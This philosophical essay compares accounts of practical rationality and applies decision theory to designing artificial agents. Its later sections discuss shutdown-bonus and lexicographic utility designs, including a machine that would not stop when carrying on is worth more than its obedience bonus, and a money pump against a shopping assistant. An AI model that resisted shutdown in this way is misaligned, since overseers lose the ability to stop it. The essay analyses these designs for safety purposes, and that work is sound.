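Mosdell's case for Smith concerns a man who feels a compulsion to clean. The man enjoys cleaning, doesn't do it to excess and harms nobody by it. It organises his life, and he remains happy with it after careful reflection. Mosdell thinks Velleman and Bratman must therefore tell him to continue. But the man can recognise that the compulsion is not a virtue and ask what someone without it would do. Mosdell adds that people learn skills similarly, as when an actor playing the Scarecrow in *The Wizard of Oz* imagines how a creature without a brain would move, or when Tiger Woods imagines what Jack Nicklaus would do.

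On Smith's account, however, it isn't obvious that the man should stop. A fully informed version of him, with coherent desires, might want him to go on enjoying his clean kitchen. Mosdell has the man look for a reason to change by asking what someone else would do, but Smith's test is what the man's own ideal self would want for him. The man's doubts about his compulsion suggest that he isn't completely satisfied with it, which would give Bratman grounds to criticise it too. The actor and the golfer use their imaginations to improve at something they already want to do well, which any of the three accounts can recommend.

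To support Velleman, Mosdell describes a student who has planned to become a lawyer, thinks hard about what he wants, and leaves college to be an artist in New York. Mosdell says that if the student stayed, his own actions would be unintelligible to him. He thinks that Bratman's account can't justify breaking with long-standing plans and that Smith's can't justify a wish few people share. But all three accounts could support the move to New York. As in Joy's case, Smith's test doesn't depend on how many people share a wish. Bratman lets people reconsider a plan when they have good reason to, and the student has good reason because he has found out that he doesn't want to be a lawyer.

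Mosdell gives two examples to show that people also need Bratman's account. In one, a man whose father was an alcoholic has never drunk and has a firm policy against it. His colleagues invite him to a bar, and he finds that deep down he would like to go. Going might also help his career, because his boss will be there. He declines, explaining that he values temperance. Mosdell concedes that with some effort Smith and Velleman might explain this too. A lifelong teetotaller can easily make sense of turning down a drink, and an ideal adviser who knew the family's history might want him to decline.

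Mosdell considers his other example harder for them. A family cooks its Thanksgiving turkey with a peculiar homemade stuffing that nobody seems to enjoy. One member doesn't want to make it but still feels he should, because it is what his family does. Mosdell thinks only Bratman can explain why he should, since traditions help give him continuity over the years as a member of that family.

"We always make it" is an intelligible explanation of why someone is chopping celery for a stuffing he dislikes. If belonging to the family matters to him, his ideal self could want him to continue for that reason. If neither the stuffing nor the tradition matters to him or anyone else, it is hard to see why Bratman's account should require him to make it, since he would have good reason to reconsider.

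The examples do support the more modest conclusion that people need to be able to imagine better versions of themselves, understand their own motives and organise their lives over time. Someone who lacked any one of these abilities would manage badly. But needing several abilities doesn't imply that there are several standards of correctness. A doctor may have to look at a patient, listen to his chest and read his blood tests to find out whether he has pneumonia, but that question still has only one right answer.

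### Models that give orders

Mosdell supports his pluralism with an analogy from the philosophy of science. He distinguishes theories, which state principles that are meant to be true, from models, which represent some features of a thing and distort others. Two true theories remain true when combined, but two useful models may not fit together, because each contains distortions. For example, James Watson and Francis Crick modeled parts of DNA with cardboard cutouts without implying that DNA contains cardboard. Mosdell suggests treating Smith's, Velleman's and Bratman's accounts as models of different features of human agency.

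He draws on two philosophers of science. Nancy Cartwright argues that the general laws of physics explain little about how real objects behave, because several causes usually act on an object at once. Physicists therefore use different models for different purposes. One model may give a rougher estimate but be easier to solve, and none is best for every purpose. Mark Wilson discusses the intensity of light around the edge of a razor blade. Theorists describe it with different functions in different regions, although it looks like a single quantity that one function should describe. They skip the places between regions where the calculation is too complicated. Wilson compares such sets of functions to the maps in an atlas.

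The analogy works well for the descriptive part of a theory of agency. A person may cook stuffing because she is loyal to a tradition, and leave law school because of something she has discovered about herself. A psychologist might need different models to explain the two actions, and both models could be true of the actions they were designed to explain.

The normative part is harder to treat in this way. A visitor can use both a map of a city's underground and a map of its hills, but Mary can't follow two accounts if one requires her to give up her jacket and the other requires her to keep it. Mosdell admits that accounts giving opposite instructions for the same occasion can't both be correct. He hopes to avoid the problem by calling them models, but Mary still has to choose between keeping the jacket and giving it up.

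Wilson's example also differs from Mosdell's pluralism in that each function applies to its own region around the blade, so a physicist who knows which region she is studying knows which function to use. Smith's and Velleman's accounts, however, both apply to Mary, on the same plane, at the same moment. When two physical models disagree about one quantity, a physicist can often measure it to find out which model is closer, but Mary has nothing comparable to measure.

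Mosdell considers whether pluralists need a principle for choosing between models. He answers that general principles are hard to find and often explain little, so we should expect the same of this one. That may be a good reason not to expect a simple formula, but we still have to choose. Doctors have no simple formula for choosing between treatments, yet they can give reasons for preferring one. If nobody could give Mary any reason to use one model instead of the other, pluralism would leave her without guidance in the case that motivated it.

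A pluralist could accept this and say that "rational" has several meanings. Mary would be rational in Velleman's sense if she kept the jacket and rational in Smith's sense if she gave it away. These verdicts are consistent, just as a car can be good for racing and bad for shopping. But Mary wants to know what to do, and on this view there may be no further answer. The pluralist could also say that Mary faces a real dilemma and will go wrong whatever she does. Some people do face such dilemmas, such as a parent who can save only one of two children. Mary's situation looks quite different, and most people would think it fairly clear what she ought to do.

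### Kinds of action and stages of life

Elijah Millgram's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a different route to pluralism. It describes philosophers who try to work out what counts as good practical reasoning from what makes something an action, but who disagree about what that is. Candace Vogler emphasises the steps that lead to an end. Velleman and Christine Korsgaard both emphasise that an action belongs to its agent, but only Korsgaard argues from this that reasons must take the form of universal principles. Katsafanas thinks that people who act also aim to meet challenges, and Tamar Schapiro compares actions to moves in a game.

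If all actions have the same essential structure, at most one of these accounts of that structure can be right. But on the pluralist view that Millgram has defended elsewhere, there are several kinds of action, and each might have its own form of good reasoning. This could provide the boundaries that Mosdell's models lack, because people would reason about an action according to its kind.

But many actions don't fall neatly into one kind. The encyclopedia gives the example of a squash player whose opponent's head is between her racket and the ball. She would win the point if she hit him, but she has a reason to stop and ask for a replay, because decent players do that. Her shot is both a step towards winning and a move in a practice with standards of conduct, so sorting it by kind doesn't settle what she should do. Squash players can settle it because they share an understanding that safety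 and courtesy limit the pursuit of points, but Smith and Velleman have no comparable understanding that would settle Mary's case.

In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram argues that philosophers wrongly assume that an agent should be unified, with goals and judgements that form one consistent pattern. In his view, human beings live their lives in segments, specialising in one activity with its own standards and later moving to another. The student who leaves law for art may be doing this, and the policies that made him a promising lawyer may be no guide to painting.

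This is a difficulty for Bratman, who explains the authority of policies by how they unify a life. Millgram also thinks that a unified agent can't properly respond to the discovery that she has been completely wrong about what matters, because she would have to use her mistaken standards to decide what to do about it. Mary is in this position, since her selfish policy doesn't count her neighbour's danger as a reason to change it.

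Dividing a life into segments could explain why different standards apply to the same person at twenty and at forty, but not how two standards apply to Mary in the few minutes before the plane lands. Unless the emergency begins a new segment of her life, she still needs to know whether to follow the standards she has or the ones Smith says she ought to have.

### Taking the means

Mosdell uses "instrumental rationality" broadly in his question, to mean everything that justifies acting for an end, including what gives the end its authority. In the narrower sense, the term means only rationality in pursuing whatever ends one has.

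Vogler's view concerns something close to the narrower sense. She holds that when someone has a reason to do something, part of the reason is always, or almost always, that it is a step towards completing what they are doing. A cook chops hazelnuts because she is making a salad. If she keeps chopping after she has finished the salad, she is making a mistake, whatever else she values. Vogler thinks people can do without other kinds of reasons but not without these. She accepts that someone can therefore be vicious without being irrational.

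Mary doesn't make the kind of mistake the cook makes. Keeping the jacket is a good means of protecting herself, and giving it away would be a good means of saving her neighbour. Smith and Velleman can agree on both points. They disagree about whether she should care which of these ends she pursues, and Vogler's standard doesn't settle that question.

The narrower standard can still cover some failures that seem to need a theory of plans. Sergio Tenenbaum argued in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) that instrumental rationality governs the pursuit of long-term and partly indefinite ends, such as writing a book, and that it can't be understood from a person's state of mind at one moment alone. An author can take any one afternoon off and still finish a book, but not if she takes off too many. If Professor Procrastinate accepts the review, wants to finish it and puts it off every day, there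 may be no day on which the delay makes a noticeable difference. Over the whole month, he has still failed to take the means to his own end. Smith, Velleman and Bratman can all recognise that failure, even if they disagree about whether he should have wanted to write the review.

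## Choosing a formal model of agency for artificial systems

An engineer who doesn't want to take sides among Smith, Velleman and Bratman might build an artificial agent on expected utility theory. The theory takes the agent's desires as given, so it seems neutral about what anyone ought to want. Whether it is neutral depends on what its mathematics proves and on what the engineer includes in the description of each outcome.

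### What a representation theorem proves

A representation theorem links a pattern of preferences to a numerical formula. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, preferences among lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if they can be represented by expected utility.

The theorem derives utilities from preferences. Bangkok has a utility of ¾ because of how the holidaymaker ranks lotteries, and that utility is not the reason she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam. The numbers are also partly arbitrary, because her preferences don't fix the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam could score 30, 25 and 10 instead of 1, ¾ and 0, since a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam would still match Bangkok: ¾ × 30 + ¼ × 10 = 25.

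In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the method to choices where the probabilities aren't given. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage proved that preferences satisfying his axioms determine a single set of probabilities, along with utilities. Richard Jeffrey's later theory rests on less artificial assumptions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same preferences can then fit two sets of probabilities that disagree even about which of two events is more likely. An observer who knew all of such an agent's preferences might therefore still not know what it believed.

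None of these theorems shows that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms, or that an agent who does satisfy them calculates anything.

### Paying for a kept resolution

In the toxin puzzle, whether a sophisticated chooser can get the money depends on how much she values keeping a resolution. If she has formed the intention to drink the toxin, she has $1,000,000 in the bank by the afternoon, and the illness from drinking would cost her $10,000. Suppose she also values keeping a resolution at r dollars. Drinking is then worth 990,000 + r and not drinking is worth 1,000,000, so drinking maximises her utility if r is more than 10,000. If r is 15,000, drinking is worth 1,005,000. She can predict at midnight that she will drink, so she can form the intention and collect the money. If r is 5,000, she can predict that she would not drink, so she cannot form the intention and gets nothing.

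The same method works for Mary and her life jacket. Suppose she values her neighbour's survival v times as much as her own. With the probabilities assumed earlier, giving up the jacket has an expected utility of 0.95 + 0.90v, and keeping it has an expected utility of 0.98 + 0.20v. She should give it up if v is more than 0.03/0.70, or about 0.043. The selfish Mary has a v of zero, and the ideal Mary of Smith's later theory has a higher one. Both maximise expected utility, so expected utility theory provides no basis for choosing between them.

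The theory is neutral in this sense only because the engineer can add whatever term makes a given choice come out best. If she may always do so, the theory rules out no choice and can't guide anyone. *What We Choose, What We Prefer* requires any account of options to leave it possible for people to violate the axioms, since the theory would otherwise be useless for many purposes.

One response is to stop treating expected utility theory as a standard and use it only to organise a description of what an agent believes and wants. Another is to restrict the descriptions, perhaps empirically, by checking them against the agent's other choices. If the woman really values keeping a resolution at $15,000, and feels the same about her other resolutions, she should turn down $12,000 to skip a run she had resolved to take. If she would skip it for $20, someone invented the $15,000 figure to fit one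 choice.

The restriction could also be normative. John Broome proposes that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. But to apply this test, we have to know whether it is rational to care about keeping a pointless resolution, which is very close to what Gauthier and Bratman disagree about.

Detailed outcomes are also a problem for Savage's theorem, which requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world. If "she drinks and so keeps her resolution" is an outcome, the woman must have preferences about an act that leads to it even in a state where she never made a resolution. The more detail an engineer includes in the outcomes, the more of these nonsensical acts the agent has to rank.

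### The axioms as conditions of making sense

Velleman argues in "The Story of Rational Action" that people have reason to obey the axioms because doing so helps them make sense of themselves. Someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms can describe himself as valuing certain things, and expecting certain events, to definite degrees, and that one description explains all his choices.

If Velleman is right, expected utility theory belongs to one side of the dispute. But people can make sense of choices that violate the axioms. A person who takes the certain $2,400 in Allais's example can say that he would never forgive himself for gambling it away. That reason is easy to understand, even though this choice and his choice from the second pair of lotteries together violate independence, as the lotteries are described. Sartre's student, for whom neither option is better, violates completeness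 but knows why he is torn. Velleman's argument works better for transitivity, since a person would find it hard to explain paying to get back what she had just traded away.

The economists Dekel and Lipman (2021) also think that the "story" of a model affects whether and how we should use it. They treat representation theorems as aids to prediction and understanding. Suppose the woman drinks the toxin. One model assumes that she values keeping a resolution at $15,000, and another assumes that she never reconsiders a plan. Both fit what she did, but if the illness had been as bad for her as losing $20,000, the first model predicts that she would leave the vial alone and the second predicts that she would drink. The story helps an economist decide which model to trust in the new case. For Velleman, though, the agent herself has to understand what she is doing.

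In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) reaches a conclusion closer to Bratman's. She argues that the core requirements of decision theory bind only people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts. Her target is the money pump argument, in which someone with cyclic preferences trades in a circle and ends up poorer. Most people agree that the trader has gone wrong, but Thoma thinks this judgement relies on the trader's more basic desires, such as the desire for money, and not on her preferences between whole outcomes. By the standard of those desires, the trader could keep her cyclic preferences and refuse the last trade. She has to give up the cycle only if she wants to choose in a stable way.

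An engineer may well want a machine's choices to be stable, because that makes the machine easier to predict. On Thoma's view, this wish for stability gives the engineer a good reason to impose the axioms, but the reason doesn't apply to every agent that has ends.

### Three jobs for one theory

People use decision theory to guide their own choices, to assess other people's, and to explain or predict what someone will do. In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez argues that no version of the theory can serve all three purposes. In her review of the book, Buchak (2009) finds this argument largely convincing.

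He first asks what utility measures. If it only summarises a person's choices, she can use the theory to make her preferences consistent, but nobody can use it to criticise her choice in a new situation. If utility measures how good outcomes really are, a critic can use the theory but she can't, because she has only her beliefs about what is good.

A formal model of an agent has to specify when two outcomes are the same. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that threatens 600 lives. People tend to prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. Yet they also tend to prefer a two-thirds chance that 600 people die to the certain loss of 400. Both choices offer the same two options, and each option has 400 expected deaths. Someone assessing these choices should treat the two descriptions as equivalent, but someone predicting them has to treat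 the descriptions as different.

For choice over time, too, different theories suit guiding an agent and assessing or explaining what she does. Sophisticated choice gives her clear guidance, but it can lead her to override later preferences that she ought to satisfy. Resolute choice treats her as one agent over time, which suits an observer who wants to assess or explain her life, but it is harder for her to use. If she prefers to honour her earlier plan when the time comes to act on it, she is just following her present preferences. If she doesn't, it is hard to see what would move her to honour it.

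Bermúdez concludes that decision theory can't do any of its jobs, because each depends on the others. He argues that people ought to bring their attitudes into line with the axioms only because they deliberate with those attitudes, so a theory that can't guide deliberation can't be used to assess it either. Buchak replies that Bermúdez's own argument already separates guidance from assessment, because a critic can assess whether someone framed her problem well even if she couldn't have deliberated about how to frame it. If Buchak is right, a different version of the theory may suit each job.

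Buchak's reply would let engineers use different models of agency for different tasks. The shopping assistant could choose purchases by keeping to its user's plans, an auditor could score them by what the user would want if better informed, and a tester could predict them from the assistant's past behaviour. These models could give conflicting results without harm, because only the first would control what the assistant bought.

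### Adding intentions to a decision tree

If plans control the assistant, the engineer needs to know how intentions relate to payoffs. In *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, van Hees and Roy (2007) give the agent in a decision tree two sets of intentions: the outcomes it intends and its plans for achieving them, which can be partial. The intended outcomes must be possible together, and the agent must be able to carry out all its plans in a single run. At least one plan must guarantee an outcome that the agent intends. Someone can therefore intend to buy a lottery ticket but can't intend to win the lottery.

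Some formal models of agency assume an ideal agent that calculates instantly and without using any resources. Such an agent can decide everything at the start, so it doesn't need Bratman's partial plans, and its intentions amount to the kind of complete plan already found in decision theory. Intentions can still break ties. If a ramp and another route both have a utility of 10 for a robot, its intention to take the ramp settles which one it takes.

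Bratman wants much more from an intention than breaking ties. If the lift's score rose from 10 to 10.1, the options would no longer be tied and the robot would switch. Bratman's planner wouldn't reconsider for a gain that small, because thinking takes time and effort.

The standard model also fails when an intention has effects of its own. In an example of Bratman's, a "terror bomber" intends to kill the children in a school, while a "strategic bomber" attacks the munitions plant next door, knowing that the children will die. The decision tree shows only that both men drop bombs, although only the first may later face trial for war crimes. Van Hees and Roy distinguish the two by adding a branch on which the school is empty. On that branch, the terror bomber would call off the raid and the strategic bomber would go ahead. The payoff can now depend on the whole plan, including what the agent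 would have done in other circumstances. An engineer could look for a machine's intentions in the same way, by changing the circumstances and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

In their model of the toxin puzzle, van Hees and Roy treat forming an intention as a move in the decision tree. The plan with the highest payoff is to form the intention to drink and then not drink, which brings the full $1,000,000. But consistency requires that anyone who plans to form an intention to drink also plans to drink, so no plan meets both requirements. Van Hees and Roy prove that some set of payoffs produces the same conflict whenever an agent can decide to form an intention and will later have an alternative to carrying it out. An engineer who programs in both requirements has to decide in advance which one takes priority.

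The accounts differ on that decision and on the axioms. Most of the entries below are inferences, since Smith and Bratman weren't trying to defend or reject a set of axioms.

| Account | Axioms | Choice over time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard decision theory | All four | Sophisticated, since the agent goes by her ranking at the time of decision |
| Smith | Transitivity, from coherence; independence, if he weights desirability by expectation; completeness only if the ideal self can rank everything | Mostly sophisticated, since the adviser allows for what the person will actually do |
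| Velleman | All four on the reading in his essay; fewer if everyday explanations are enough | Do what the agent can best explain, given what he expects of himself |
| Bratman | None directly, since his norms govern intentions; plans can settle choices that preferences leave open | Keep the plan unless there is good reason to reconsider; expected regret counts |
| Gauthier and McClennen | May do without an axiom whose only defence is a money pump, since a resolute agent can avoid the pump | Resolute, though Gauthier releases the agent from a plan that has left her worse off |

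### What carries over to machines

Mosdell's claim that people need all three accounts depends on the fact that people get tired, discover their own motives late, and are tempted by what is in front of them. A machine need not share these weaknesses, so it may not need all three.

*Math for AI safety (2026)* considers the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback. An agent with ten possible actions at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ sequences to compare, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion sequences a second. Real machines have to take shortcuts. One is committing to a plan, which helped agents in the Tileworld when planning took time.

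The philosopher Jennifer Morton argues that the norms of deliberation depend on an agent's psychological capacities and its surroundings. On a view like hers, it makes little sense to ask whether rationality as such requires a machine to keep its plans. A hospital robot should rarely reconsider its timetable if nurses arrange their work around it. A program that trades alone in a fast market and can recalculate with very little computation might do better to reconsider every second. The same program could need different norms in the hospital.

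This approach helps us decide how an agent should deliberate, but helps less with what it should pursue. Knowing how fast a machine can think and who relies on it won't settle whether it should care about a drowning stranger. Smith hoped to answer such questions from the nature of agency, a strategy Leffler (2019) discusses as constitutivism.

Enoch objected to this strategy that someone can ask why she should be an agent rather than a shmagent. A defender of constitutivism can answer that a person who asks this is already deliberating, so she can't step outside agency to ask it. An engineer can ask whether a machine should be an agent from outside that machine's agency, because she asks before it exists. She may build a system that aims to make sense to itself, or one that books train tickets and has no such aim. If action has a constitutive aim, that gives her no reason to prefer the first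 system. Her reasons for choosing either system come from what its users need and what it might do to other people.

The weakest step in Smith's argument also matters less to the designer. He has to show that every ideal agent cares about strangers, but she can try to train a machine to help people and not interfere with them whether or not this follows from the idea of an agent. She can't safely assume, though, that a machine will come closer to caring about others as it comes closer to ideal agency, because if Smith is wrong, it could become much better at getting what it wants and remain as selfish as Mary.

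### Whether advanced AI will maximise expected utility

The engineer's choice of model would matter less if capable machines became expected utility maximisers regardless of what she intended. *Math for AI safety* describes this view and a rival view that agents are active predictors. It gives two reasons for the first view. One is the coherence theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The other is that developers mostly train agents by reinforcement learning, which scores actions with a numerical reward and so makes the objective explicit.

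Neither ground is conclusive. The theorems apply only to agents that satisfy the axioms, and Thornley's agents are designed to violate completeness. Training may also produce an agent that pursues something other than the reward its developers wrote down. *Math for AI safety* says that a theory able to predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance, which suggests that nobody has one yet.

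The prediction can also be empty. *Math for AI safety* assigns utilities to trajectories, meaning whole courses of events. Any machine, even a thermostat, maximises utility if we assign 1 to the trajectory it in fact follows and 0 to all the others. To say anything about how advanced AI will behave, a forecaster has to limit what the utility function may depend on, for example to how much money the machine's owner has at the end.

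*Utility Engineering (2025)* elicits a language model's preferences among outcomes, computes utilities from them, and tests whether the model's value for a lottery matches the lottery's expected utility. If a model's choices give one outcome a utility of 10 and another a utility of 2, a fair coin toss between them should have a utility of 6. A model that valued the toss at 3 would fail the test, because it would not be maximising expected utility on that scale. A model that passed would have shown only that its answers are coherent, and it might act quite differently if it controlled a bank account.

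Whether developers should want a maximiser is a separate question. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities (2025)* examines it for machines that people need to be able to switch off. One design gives the machine a bonus, on top of the value of its task, for obeying a shutdown instruction. This works only if the bonus exceeds the value of carrying on. With a bonus of 100, the machine stops when carrying on would be worth 60, but not when it would be worth 150.

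The alternative is a lexicographic utility, which ranks options by obedience first and by the task only when obedience is equal, much as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letter only when their first letters match. No task is then valuable enough to justify disobedience. But this violates the continuity axiom, because no gain on the task can outweigh even a minute extra chance of disobedience.

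Under uncertainty this becomes awkward, since almost anything a machine does carries some small risk. If a robot has a one in a billion chance of missing a shutdown signal in the lift and a one in two billion chance on the ramp, it has to take the ramp, even if the medicine arrives an hour late. The engineer could tell it to ignore differences smaller than one in a million, but then the robot could accept a series of changes that are each too small to count but add up to a serious risk. There are good reasons not to build a pure maximiser for this purpose, but the replacement needs almost as much care to design.

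### Four policies

An engineer who can't decide between Smith's, Velleman's and Bratman's accounts of agency has at least four options. She can use one model for everything, use a different model for each task, weight the models by her confidence in each, or refer conflicts to a person. These options differ in how easily someone can exploit the machine, how well people can predict its behavior, and whether it needs a further principle to decide between the accounts.

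A system that uses one model of agency throughout is the easiest to predict. If the model ranks all options completely and consistently, and the ranking stays fixed, nobody can lead the system through a cycle of trades that leaves it worse off. A system that strictly keeps to plans has other weaknesses. For example, a user can get round his spending limit by ordering four cheaper pairs of headphones. The engineer needs a principle for choosing the model, but only once. However, a mistake would affect far more people than one person's wrong theory of rationality, which leads her to misjudge only her own life, because an assistant with a million users would repeat the misjudgement in every household.

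Using a model for each task fits Morton's view, but others can exploit the boundaries between tasks. The shopping assistant might, for example, judge new purchases by its user's informed desires and existing contracts by his plans. As a purchase, phone contract Y looks better than contract X by 8 euros, so the assistant will pay a 5 euro fee to switch to it. As part of the budget, X is the contract he planned on, and the assistant values returning to it at 8 euros, so it will pay another 5 euros to go back. A phone company that alternately labels its messages "special offer" and "budget reminder" can collect 50 euros in ten switches. Each model is consistent, but the money pump works because the company determines which one the assistant uses. The engineer can prevent this by fixing in advance which model applies to which decision, but someone has to decide where the boundaries lie, and in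 cases like Mary's the accounts give conflicting guidance about a single decision.

The third policy treats the accounts as rival hypotheses. Suppose the engineer's credence, or degree of confidence, is 0.5 in Smith's account, 0.2 in Velleman's and 0.3 in Bratman's. The user wants the headphones, and this time the chance that he will regret them is only 0.3, so buying scores 50 on Smith's account. It scores 20 on Velleman's, because exceeding his limit is in character, and −100 on Bratman's, because it breaks his plan. The weighted total is 0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.3 × (−100) = −1, so the assistant refuses.

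If breaking the plan had counted as −90, the total would have been 2 and the assistant would have bought the headphones. None of the accounts determines whether −100 or −90 is right. A representation theorem doesn't fix the unit of each utility scale, so it provides no exchange rate between scales, and Bratman didn't express his norms in numbers. The engineer has to invent the rate, which means adding the further principle she was hoping to avoid.

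Once she has fixed the rate and the credences, the assistant has a single ranking and nobody can exploit it with a money pump. Its choices are still hard to predict near the tipping point, and argument can change them. If the user persuades it to move a tenth of its credence from Bratman to Velleman, the total becomes 25 + 6 − 20 = 11, and he gets his headphones.

Referring conflicts to a person avoids the need for an exchange rate between the models. The assistant runs all three, acts when they agree, and asks when they don't, so its behaviour is predictable only when they agree. But a seller can now try to influence the user instead of the software, and a user who gets twenty questions a week may start approving everything. The engineer also still needs a further principle to decide whom to ask and when. The user may give one answer in the shop and another the next morning, and if buying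 the headphones would leave his flatmate without the rent money, the flatmate has a claim to be asked too.

Combining the first and last policies is probably the most workable approach. One model controls what the machine does, so that nobody can exploit conflicts between models. The others only check its decisions, and refer a decision to a person if they rate it very poorly and it can wait. For an assistant with access to someone's money, a planning model with an override is a reasonable choice of controlling model, because the user can see in advance what it will do and can change the instructions.

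The engineer has to choose a default for decisions that can't wait. Refusing to order headphones is usually safe, because the user can try again tomorrow. But a hospital robot that finds a collapsed patient in the corridor needs a default other than continuing its delivery.
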